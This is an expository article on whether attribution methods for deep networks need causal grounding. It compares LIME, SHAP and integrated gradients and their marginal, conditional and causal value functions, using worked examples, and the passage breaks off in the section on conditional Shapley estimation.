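# Do attribution methods for deep networks need causal grounding?

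## What attribution methods do, and what a causal claim adds

An attribution method scores how much each input to a trained machine-learning model contributed to a given output. The model is often a deep network, which has many layers of simple units and is hard to interpret directly. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has flu. The doctor learns from the scores that sneezing and headache supported the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. People use such scores to decide whether to trust a prediction and to find faults in a model. Some also use them to learn about the world that produced the data, which is much riskier.

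The *predictor* is the trained model being explained, a function $f$ that maps a list of inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ to a number. An *attribution* is the score for one input's contribution to one output. A *model-agnostic* method uses only the predictor's inputs and outputs. Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, assume that the user knows nothing about the predictor's structure, parameters or training objective, and can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. Such a method can explain any predictor, including a deep network or a forest of decision trees.

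### LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) approximates a complicated predictor by a simple one that is roughly right near the case at hand. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the case as a row of switches $z'$, where 1 means that a word or a patch of an image is present and 0 that it is absent. The method turns switches off at random, often thousands of times, and runs the predictor on each altered case $z$. It then fits a linear model $g(z') = w \cdot z'$ to the outputs by minimising

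$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr),$$

with a cap on how many weights may differ from zero. Here $D$ measures the distance from the original case and $\sigma$ sets how fast the importance of distant samples fades. The fitted weights $w$ are the attributions. Applied to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data, LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting". That word came from the message headers. It occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

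Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In attribution the players are the inputs. Write $v(S)$ for the predictor's expected output when one knows only the inputs in the set $S$; this rule is the *value function*. Start by knowing nothing, reveal the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change in $v$ when it arrives. Since the credit depends on the order of arrival, the method averages over all $n!$ orders, which gives

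$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $N$ is the set of all inputs. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. The scores add up to the gap between this prediction and the average prediction.

The best-known use of the formula is SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of scores, only this formula meets three conditions. The scores must sum to the prediction (counting a base value), an absent input must score zero, and an input's score must not fall if the predictor changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before to every subset of the other inputs. Calculating the scores exactly requires evaluating $v$ on all $2^n$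 subsets, so their Kernel SHAP procedure samples subsets and estimates the scores by weighted linear regression, which makes it closely related to LIME. The uniqueness result holds for a given $v$, but different choices of $v$ yield different Shapley values for the same prediction.

Integrated gradients uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) show in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a network of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(u)$ equals $u$ when $u$ is positive and 0 otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the curve has gone flat by $x = 1$. The gradient at 2 is therefore zero, and $x$ gets no credit for a change that it alone produced. Their remedy is to pick a *baseline* $x'$, a value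 for comparison, and to collect the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score for $x$ is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Two networks that give the same output on every input get the same integrated gradients scores, however differently they are built, although the method is not strictly model-agnostic because it needs access to gradients.

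These methods can disagree even when they share a baseline. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley formula splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result is somewhat subjective. Methods also disagree beyond toy functions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

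### What replaces a removed input

All three methods compare the prediction with what it would have been without some input. A predictor built for ten inputs still needs ten numbers, so the missing input has to be replaced with something. LIME greys out the missing patch of an image. Integrated gradients uses its baseline, typically a black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that carries no signal and has a prediction near zero. But with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the picture has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and so scores zero by construction, even where its darkness determined the prediction.

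In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) sorted 26 methods partly by how they handle removed inputs. Some insert zeros or other default values, some blur the image, and others draw replacements from a generative model or average over a distribution. A few train a separate predictor for each set of inputs, so they compare the outputs of different predictors.

For Shapley values the replacement rule sits inside the value function. Let $x_S$ be the values of the inputs in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing ones. Most of the dispute over causal grounding involves three rules:

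- The *marginal* value function draws the missing inputs from their usual joint distribution and ignores the fixed ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$.
- The *conditional* value function draws them from their distribution given the observed values of the fixed ones: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- The *causal* value function lets them respond as they would in the world if somebody set the fixed ones from outside: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$.

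If the inputs neither influence one another nor share any causes, the three value functions coincide, but real inputs rarely meet this condition. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, then computed it with the marginal one, on the simplifying assumption that inputs are independent. Much of the literature calls the marginal value function "interventional", a name that at first sight better suits the causal one.

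### Interventions, with ice cream

The symbol $do$ belongs to the theory of structural causal models, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, that state how the variable arises from its direct causes and from noise. The stock example is the correlation between ice cream sales and drownings, which *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) sets out in formulas. Hot spells raise the demand for ice cream and also send more people into the water. As a structural causal model:

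$$\begin{aligned}
\text{heat} &= \text{noise}_1\\
\text{sales} &= g(\text{heat}, \text{noise}_2)\\
\text{swimmers} &= h(\text{heat}, \text{noise}_3)\\
\text{drownings} &= k(\text{swimmers}, \text{heat}, \text{noise}_4)
\end{aligned}$$

Sales do not appear in the equation for drownings. Heat is a *confounder*, a common cause that makes sales and drownings move together although neither affects the other. The number of swimmers is a *mediator*, a variable through which heat affects drownings. The *total effect* of heat on drownings includes the effect of the extra swimmers it brings. Its *direct effect* is what remains when the number of swimmers is held fixed. Heat might have a direct effect because overheated people jump into cold water and go into shock.

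An *intervention*, $do(\text{sales} = \text{high})$, replaces the equation for sales with the constant "high" and leaves the other equations unchanged, so sales no longer carry any information about the weather.

In an invented example, half of all summer days are hot, and ice cream sales are high on 80% of hot days and 20% of cool ones. A stretch of coast averages three drownings on a hot day and one on a cool day. Of the days with high sales, 80% are hot, so those days average $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 1 = 2.6$ drownings. Days with low sales average 1.4. If the town subsidised ice cream so heavily that sales were high every day, half the days would still be hot, and the average would be 2. It would also be 2 if the town banned ice cream. Expected drownings are therefore 1.2 higher on days when high sales are observed than on days when low sales are, even though changing sales has no effect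 on drownings.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the general recipe for a single common cause $Z$ of $X$ and $Y$:

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x, z)\,P(z).$$

One compares hot days with hot days and cool days with cool days, then weights the comparisons by how common each kind of day is. This method requires the assumption that $Z$ is the only common cause, which Pearl points out the data can neither confirm nor refute in the three-variable case.

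He sorts questions of this kind into three levels. *Association* is about what we can infer from an observation, such as how many drownings lifeguards should expect on a day when ice cream sales are high. *Intervention* is about what would follow from an action, such as banning ice cream. *Counterfactuals* are about how a particular case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a man who drowned last Saturday, when sales were high, would have lived had the kiosks been shut. Observational data alone cannot settle a question about interventions, and experiments alone cannot settle a counterfactual one, because nobody can rerun that Saturday with the kiosks shut. A fully specified structural causal model can answer questions at all three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) takes as its starting definition.

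The same summer example shows how the three value functions differ. Suppose a predictor estimates drownings as $f = 1 + 1.5 \times \text{heat} + 0.5 \times \text{sales}$, where heat is 1 on hot days and 0 on cool days, and sales is 1 when sales are high and 0 when they are low. The predictor gives sales some weight even though they have no effect on drownings, which often happens when inputs are correlated. On a hot day with high sales it predicts 3, and its average prediction is 2, so there is a difference of 1 to divide between heat and sales.

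| Value function | $v$ with only sales fixed | $v$ with only heat fixed | Score for sales | Score for heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 2.25 | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 2.70 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Causal | 2.25 | 2.90 | 0.175 | 0.825 |

Under the conditional rule, observing high sales raises the probability of heat from 50% to 80%, and sales get credit for that information. Under the causal rule, setting the heat high raises sales, but setting sales high doesn't change the weather, so credit shifts from sales to heat. The marginal rule ignores the link between heat and sales, so the scores reflect only the predictor's coefficients.

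### Two effects that are easy to confuse

Every number in that table concerns the predictor's output. The *effect on the prediction* is how the output changes when an input changes, while the *effect in the world* is how the real outcome would change if the real variable did. Suppose a simpler predictor's only input is ice cream sales. Its best forecast is 2.6 drownings when sales are high and 1.4 when they are low, so switching the input from low to high has an effect of 1.2 on the prediction, but the effect in the world is zero. The predictor still works as a forecasting tool, and a lifeguard service without a thermometer could use it to plan shifts.

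The same confusion can arise in business forecasts. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers of a subscription service and gave advertising a coefficient of zero in the equation for renewals. They then trained a predictor and explained it with SHAP, which ranked advertising spend among the three most important inputs. Higher spend went with a higher predicted chance of renewal. The simulated firm had spent more on heavy users and people with a recent upgrade, who renewed more anyway, and a predictor trained to stay simple tends to use one input that summarises several causes. The results were worse for discounts, whose true effect was small and positive. The predictor had learned a negative relationship because sales staff gave the largest discounts to customers who had little need for the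 product.

SHAP described the predictor correctly in both cases, but it would be a mistake to treat that description as advice on what to do. To estimate the effect of advertising in the world, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts both the advertising and the renewals from the confounders and then checks whether the unexplained part of one tracks the unexplained part of the other. It found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The technique could work for advertising because the data included everything that drove the advertising budget. It could not do the same for discounts, because the data left out the customers' need for the product, which drove them. *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail* (2025) likewise reports that, on real retail data, the same technique got the sign of a causal effect right because it included several confounders.

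The literature uses "causal" for both kinds of effect, so the word alone does little to show which one is meant. Khademi and Honavar call their scores causal attributions. They estimate each input's average effect on the predictor's output, much as a medical researcher would estimate a drug's average effect on an outcome. Sarpong and Commey hold that most attribution methods measure association relative to some reference, and become causal only under assumptions that few studies state about how the data arose.

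All this is harder to ignore in time series. A sales forecasting model typically takes *lags* as inputs, which are past values such as sales, prices and temperature one or two days ago. These series usually show *autocorrelation*, meaning each value resembles the ones shortly before it, and the earlier value is often a cause of the later one. For example, if a promotion on Monday empties the shelves, Tuesday's sales fall. Changing Monday's values without changing Tuesday's may therefore create an *off-distribution input*, a combination of values that does not occur in the data.

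The field also has its own notion of cause, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series *Granger-causes* another if its past improves forecasts of the other beyond what the rest of the available history provides. This describes prediction, at the level of association. For example, if kiosks stock up whenever the weather service forecasts a hot weekend, their orders will Granger-cause drownings in any dataset that lacks those forecasts.

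Researchers disagree about how much causal grounding an attribution for a deep network needs. Some, including Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that a program's inputs already cause its output, so changing the inputs provides enough causal grounding. Others object that this gives the predictor impossible cases, and want explanations to use only combinations of inputs found in the data. A third group, including Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) in *Causal Shapley Values*, requires a change in one input to carry through to the inputs it affects in the world. Still others hold that a score computed from inputs and outputs is not enough without an intervention on the network's internal parts to test the mechanism.

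## The view that changing a model's inputs is causal enough

A trained network is a program, and its inputs cause its output. If somebody changes one input number and reruns the program, any difference in the output comes from that change. Medical researchers need randomised trials because they cannot set a patient's blood pressure at will and keep everything else the same. Anyone with access to a predictor can set its inputs this way, as often as they like. They can even answer counterfactual questions, for example by rerunning last Saturday's forecast with a different sales figure. On this view, an attribution needs no causal model of the world, because it explains only the program.

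Two papers from 2019 gave the view its present form. Janzing and colleagues used it to decide which value function Shapley values need. In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues used it to build one of the first explicitly causal attribution methods for neural networks.

### Typing "hot" into the program

Janzing and colleagues distinguish each real feature of the object, $\tilde X_j$, from the number $X_j$ that goes into the program. The two are normally equal, but a user can enter a different number. Likewise, $Y$ is the program's output, not the real outcome it predicts. In the resulting causal diagram, each real feature has an arrow to its own number, and each number has an arrow to $Y$, but no number has an arrow to another number. The real features may influence one another in any way.

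The next step is standard causal inference. Suppose that three inputs share a hidden common cause $Z$ and that all three affect $Y$. Someone who observes $X_1 = x_1$ learns something about $Z$, and so about $X_2$ and $X_3$, and the expected value of $Y$ shifts partly on their account. This indirect route from $X_1$ back to $Z$ and then forward to $Y$ is a *back-door path*. Holding $X_2$ and $X_3$ fixed blocks it, and one then averages over the values they usually take:

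$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\, dx_2\, dx_3 .$$

This is Pearl's adjustment for a common cause, with $X_2$ and $X_3$ in place of the weather. It does not require measuring $Z$. The weight $p(x_2, x_3)$ is how common each pair of values is overall, since setting $X_1$ does not change how $X_2$ and $X_3$ are related. If $p(x_2, x_3 \mid x_1)$ replaced it, the formula would give the ordinary conditional expectation, and the back-door path would no longer be blocked.

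For a deterministic program, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]$ is simply $f(x_1, x_2, x_3)$. The integral is therefore the average output when $x_1$ stays fixed and the other inputs come from their usual joint distribution. The same holds for any set $S$ of inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. The only causal knowledge used to derive it is that the program's inputs cause its output.

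In the ice cream example, the expected forecast with only heat fixed was 2.75 under the marginal rule and 2.90 under the causal one. Both figures describe an intervention. We would expect 2.90 if somebody heated the town, which would also raise ice cream sales, and 2.75 if somebody just typed "hot" into the program, which would leave sales unchanged. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) accordingly treats the marginal rule as a special case of the causal one, for a diagram without arrows between the inputs. That explains why so much of the literature calls the marginal rule "interventional".

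Janzing and colleagues concluded that the marginal rule, which Lundberg and Lee used as a shortcut, was right and that the conditional theory behind it was wrong. They wrote partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation. They credit the idea to Datta, Sen and Zick, whose 2016 work on algorithmic transparency contained it in a more abstract form.

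### An input that the predictor ignores

Their case against the conditional rule rests on a small example. A predictor has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns the first: $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. In the data the two inputs are always equal, and each value occurs half the time.

| Inputs fixed | Conditional $v$ | Marginal $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | $x_2$ | 1/2 |
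| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The rules differ only in the third row. Under the conditional rule, learning $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the output. If $x_2$ is added first, it contributes $x_2 - 1/2$, which equals $x_1 - 1/2$ because the inputs are equal. If it is added second, it contributes 0. The average is $x_1/2 - 1/4$, so when both inputs are 1, the unused input scores 1/4, the same as the input that determines the output. Under the marginal rule, the unused input contributes 0 in either order.

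The Shapley formula guarantees a score of zero only to a player who contributes nothing to the value function $v$. Under the conditional rule, $x_2$ does change $v$, so it can receive a nonzero score even though changing $x_2$ never changes the output of $f$.

The problem arises even when the correlation is imperfect. In *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, Rozenfeld (2024) analyzes a linear predictor with two inputs, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, whose correlation is $\rho$. If the first input has a coefficient of 0 and the second has a coefficient of $\beta_2$, the first still gets a conditional score of $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\beta_2 x_1$. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index still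 received a share of the credit under the conditional rule because it correlates with those inputs. Chen and colleagues see a use for this, since a model can depend on a sensitive characteristic through its correlates even after developers remove the characteristic itself.

Janzing and colleagues also tested linear predictors numerically, taking the correct score for input $j$ to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean, $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. They used simulated Gaussian data with three and with ten inputs, and smartphone motion data with 10,299 records, from which they picked a few features at random for each of 1,000 runs. The marginal scores came much closer to the target than the conditional scores did. This result supports marginal scores less than it seems to, because the marginal Shapley value for a linear predictor equals this target exactly. The tests therefore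 measured how far the conditional scores lie from the marginal ones. Someone who wanted to know how informative each input is would not have accepted the target.

A similar argument starts from Granger's notion of cause. In *CXPlain*, Schwab and Karlen (2019) train a second model to predict how much the predictor's error will rise when an input is masked. They argue that the scores are causal because a program meets both of Granger's conditions: its inputs always come before its output, and nothing else affects the output. In general, they note, observation cannot verify these conditions.

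### The network as a structural causal model

Chattopadhyay and colleagues arrived at the same place from the architecture of the network. In a feedforward network, signals pass only from each layer to the next, so the value of every unit is a function of the layer before it. That is already a structural causal model, with noise entering only at the inputs. Substituting each layer's equations into the next eliminates the hidden layers and leaves the output as a function of the inputs. The attribution of input $x_i$ at the value $\alpha$ is its *average causal effect*:

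$$\mathrm{ACE}_i(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] - \mathbb{E}_{a}\bigl[\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = a)]\,\bigr].$$

The second term, the baseline, is the average expected output over all settings $a$ in the input's range, weighted equally unless the user has reason to weight them differently. If the expected output is the same at every setting, the input's score is zero.

To calculate this, they assume that no input causes another, although inputs may share hidden causes. They defend the assumption with the example of a picture, where a painter can recolour one patch without changing the neighbouring pixels. Under this assumption, setting $x_i$ leaves the distribution of the other inputs unchanged, so the first term becomes the marginal value function with only $x_i$ fixed. Janzing and colleagues need no such assumption about the real features, because their diagram separates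 those features from the numbers in the program.

A direct estimate would require running the network on the whole training set for every value of $\alpha$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues instead approximate the network near the average input by a second-order Taylor expansion, which keeps its slope and its curvature and drops everything finer. Averaging the expansion gives

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid do(x_i = \alpha)] \approx f(\mu) + \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\nabla^2 f(\mu)\, \Sigma\bigr).$$

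Here $\mu$ is the vector of average inputs with its $i$-th entry replaced by $\alpha$, and $\nabla^2 f$ is the matrix of second derivatives. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, with zeros in the row and column of $x_i$. The slope drops out because deviations above and below the average cancel. The zeros represent the intervention, since an input that somebody has set no longer varies with the others. Fitting a polynomial to the results for several values of $\alpha$ then gives a curve of the input's effect over its whole range. A further shortcut for the second derivatives cut the time for one calculation on a network for handwritten digits from 3.04 seconds to 0.04.

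For the product $f = ab$ with $a = 3$, the first term of the average causal effect is $3\,\mathbb{E}[b]$, whatever the value of $b$ in the case at hand. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of $(2,2)$, gives $a$ a score of about 3.5 for the input $(3, 5)$ and 51 for $(3, 100)$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues count this difference as a bias, because $a$ is the same in both cases. But raising $a$ from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output in the first case and 100 in the second. An average causal effect averages over the other inputs, so it can be a poor explanation of a single prediction when inputs interact. Average causal effects also do not add up to the prediction, though the method's designers do not regard this as a requirement.

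Their experiments are mostly demonstrations on small problems. On the iris data, the curves showed that small petals made the network more likely to predict one species and large petals another, which agreed with a decision tree trained on the same flowers. The derivation assumes smooth units, but this network used ReLU units. Their second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula misses the bends they introduce. In another test, they explained a network that generates images of digits from a short list of codes. The code for each digit had a positive effect on the pixels where that digit appears, while two other codes controlled the rotation and size of an 8.

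The most informative test used artificial sequences of ten to fifteen numbers. The first three numbers clustered around 1 in one class and around −1 in the other, and the rest were noise around 0. A recurrent network with a single gated recurrent unit (GRU), which reads a sequence one number at a time, learned to classify the sequences with 98.94% accuracy. Integrated gradients gave positive scores to all three informative numbers, as one would expect from how the data were generated, but the average causal effect of the third was zero. To check which method was right, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced one number at a time with noise in a million test sequences. Replacing the first number changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none.

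They conclude that the network never used the third number. This makes the case a good example of an attribution that describes the predictor correctly where knowledge of the data would mislead. But the check counted only changes of class, so it would miss smaller shifts in the output. It also left the first two numbers in place each time, so it could not show whether the third served as a backup for them.

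### When outputs become inputs

The sequences in the GRU test satisfied the assumption that no input causes another, because each number depended on the class and on chance but not on the number before it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when a recurrent network takes its own output as the next input, as forecasting models do when they predict several steps ahead.

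Suppose a model forecasts a day's sales as 0.5 times the previous day's sales plus 0.3 times the sales of the day before that. If Monday's and Tuesday's sales are both known, raising Monday's figure by 10 raises the forecast for Wednesday by 3. If only Monday's sales are known, the model has to forecast Tuesday's sales and use that forecast as an input. The same change then raises the Tuesday forecast by 5 and the Wednesday forecast by $0.5 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 10 = 5.5$. Both numbers are effects of the same input on the output of the same program. The marginal value function does not capture the second effect, because it draws Tuesday's figure from its usual distribution as if Monday's had not changed.

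In such a case, the means and covariances of the training data no longer describe the inputs after an intervention. Chattopadhyay and colleagues therefore take every training sequence, set the chosen input to $\alpha$, and run the network forward on its own outputs. They compute new means and covariances from the resulting sequences and use them in the Taylor formula. This requires a pass through the training sequences for each value of each input. To limit the work, they estimate how many steps back an input can still matter and ignore anything earlier.

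They applied the procedure to flight recordings published by NASA. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), another recurrent design, which predicted the course of a flight and took each prediction as its next input. Inputs affected its predictions for about 20 seconds. One flight had landed on a slippery runway where the pilot could not brake in time. The scores for its sideways acceleration a minute after touchdown showed strong effects from sideways and forward acceleration, pitch and roll over the preceding seven seconds or so. This fits the official report. The scores for a normal flight showed no particular pattern. Integrated gradients did not separate the two flights as clearly. This comparison of two flights by eye shows little more than that the procedure can be carried out on real data.

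The repair is consistent with the view because the link between one input and the next is part of the program. Running the program reveals the link, without any knowledge of how aircraft behave. But rerunning the network cannot reveal links outside the program. When every input comes from a record, as in the first version of the sales forecast, Monday's sales may still have affected Tuesday's by emptying the shelves. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat recurrent networks without such feedback just like feedforward ones, which amounts to assuming that successive values in the record do not cause each other. That assumption is true of the program but false for most real time series.

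### Inputs that never occur

When inputs depend on one another, the marginal rule produces off-distribution inputs. Rozenfeld gives the example of a predictor that takes a person's age and whether they hold a driving licence. Mixing these values freely produces licensed drivers under 16. According to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), the predictor has learned little about such cases, and its output for them need not be relevant to normal cases.

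A defender can answer that the model's output for an impossible case is still its output. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that replacing the input of a single trained model changed its prediction. But they object that training data do not constrain how a network responds to a mask token it never saw, so its response depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. People who read an attribution expect it to reflect what the network learned.

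A SHAP author gave a stronger reply in the GitHub discussion *TreeSHAP is not exact*. If two inputs are perfectly correlated and the predictor depends on only one of them, the only way to find out which one by changing inputs is to try combinations outside the data. In the example of the two equal inputs, the predictors $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ agree on $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the only cases that occur, and differ on $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Any method that uses only the predictors' outputs on cases that occur must therefore explain $f$ and $g$ identically. The marginal rule can give $x_2$ an attribution of zero for $f$ only because it also evaluates $f$ on the impossible pairs.

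Whether the difference matters depends on whether the inputs will keep varying together. If they are readings from two thermometers side by side, an engineer has good reason to ask which one the program relies on, because one of them will fail some day. Someone debugging code generally wants to know what it does with strange input as well as normal input, which is a good reason to run the program on strange inputs. It is a weaker reason to average the results into the score for an ordinary prediction, because odd behaviour on cases that never happen can hide or distort what the predictor does with the ones that do. Rozenfeld considers this a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, which leaves the marginal rule sound in principle, but that may not help someone who has to act on the scores.

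### What later work kept

Software largely follows this argument. SHAP's documentation describes the "interventional" option for tree models as following "the rules dictated by causal inference" and cites the 2019 paper. The package uses that option by default whenever the user supplies background data. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal rule has also become dominant in research, and cites the rule's causal interpretation as one reason.

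The claim that the marginal rule is right for every purpose has less support. Chen and colleagues, who include both of SHAP's original authors, hold that the choice depends on whether one wants to explain the model or the data. In one of their tests, they replaced loan applicants' most important features with the average value, one at a time, in the order the scores suggested. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with marginal scores. This was to be expected, because the model was linear in the log odds, and the marginal score is then exactly the change in log odds that such a replacement brings. The test also changed only numbers in a table, whereas a real applicant who paid off a debt might alter several inputs at once.

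In the other test, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated drug response, and the aim was to find them. Conditional scores found more of them, because the fitted model had picked one gene from each correlated group and ignored the rest. In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) accepts that the marginal rule has a principled causal reading, but argues that the two rules measure different quantities. He considers the extrapolation a real drawback for someone asking which inputs carry information. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend the marginal rule for debugging, implicitly assuming that one can change the inputs independently.

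Rozenfeld goes further than the 2019 paper and rejects the conditional rule altogether. He shows that when two inputs are correlated, the rule averages the scores they would get if the first caused the second and if the second caused the first. He concludes that the rule treats correlation as causation. His algebra is correct, but his objection holds only if one reads the conditional score as a causal claim, and people who use it to measure information do not read it that way.

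Later work also treats the network as a causal model but drops the main assumption, that its inputs have no links between them. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023), co-written by one of the researchers behind the average causal effect, argues that a network without such links can show only direct effects. In its example, a person's social background affects income partly through education and job, and an ordinary network has no path for that influence. The paper proposes building the links into the network during training. This requires at least a partial causal diagram of the world, whereas the main attraction of the original view was that it needed no such diagram.

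Two of the three researchers who made the case for marginal values in 2019 have since modified it as well. Taufiq and colleagues still hold that intervening is the right way to fix an input, but they want to count only the results that fall within a region $\mathcal Z$ of realistic cases:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\, X \in \mathcal Z].$$

Counting only realistic inputs protects the scores from a predictor's behaviour on impossible inputs, including behaviour that someone planted to conceal a bias. But it can also give credit to an input the predictor doesn't use. For the predictor $f = x_1$, if only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ count as realistic, setting $x_2 = 1$ leaves only cases with $x_1 = 1$, so $v$ rises from 1/2 to 1. The unused input $x_2$ again gets a score of 1/4, as it did under the conditional rule.

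## The view that explanations should stay within the data

Training corrects a predictor only on cases that occur, so two predictors can agree on every real case and differ greatly elsewhere. The data provide no basis for preferring one to the other. Those who want explanations to stay within the data conclude that such predictors should get the same explanation. An attribution then describes what we can learn about the prediction from each input, without asking what would happen if we changed any of them.

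Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a dataset that makes the problem easy to see. Two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. An analyst has added a third, $x_3 = x_1x_2$. Here are three predictors one could fit to it, with their scores for the record $(1, 2, 2)$:

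| Predictor | Rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | Marginal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2$ | Marginal | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $11x_3 - 10x_1x_2$ | Marginal | −10 | −10 | 22 |
| Any of the three | Conditional | 1/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

All three predict 2 for this record, and they agree on every other record that could exist. The marginal rule scores them differently because it combines $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ with values of $x_3$ from other records. If the third predictor used 10,000 instead of 10, its scores under this rule would run into the tens of thousands. Under the conditional rule, the expected prediction is 0 until one knows either $x_3$ or both of the other inputs, and then it is 2. In four of the six orders, learning $x_3$ changes the expected prediction from 0 to 2, so $x_3$ gets two thirds of the credit.

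Real data have the same problem. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) mentions census records in which the marginal rule can produce a husband who has never married. The marginal rule also makes fraud possible. Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the scores look fair. Taufiq and colleagues restrict their interventions to realistic cases partly to block this trick. The case for staying within the data is weaker where the inputs may later stop moving together, as with the two thermometers, because the model's behaviour outside today's data will then matter.

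### Filling in what is missing

SHAP's original definition already used the conditional rule. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) kept that definition in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* and set out to replace the shortcut that assumes independent inputs. They justified the conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ as the guess at the prediction that minimizes expected squared error when only the inputs in $S$ are known. An input's conditional Shapley value is the average change in that guess when the input is learned, taken over all orders of learning the inputs.

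The conditional distributions are unknown, and nearly every subset of the inputs has a different one, which makes them difficult to work with. Aas and colleagues proposed four ways to estimate them.

The simplest treats the inputs as jointly normal. If $\mu$ is their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, the missing inputs are also normal once the others are fixed. Let $B = \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}$ hold the regression coefficients for predicting the missing inputs from the fixed ones. The mean and covariance of the missing inputs are then

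$$\mu_{\bar S} + B\,(x_S - \mu_S) \quad\text{and}\quad \Sigma_{\bar S\bar S} - B\,\Sigma_{S\bar S}.$$

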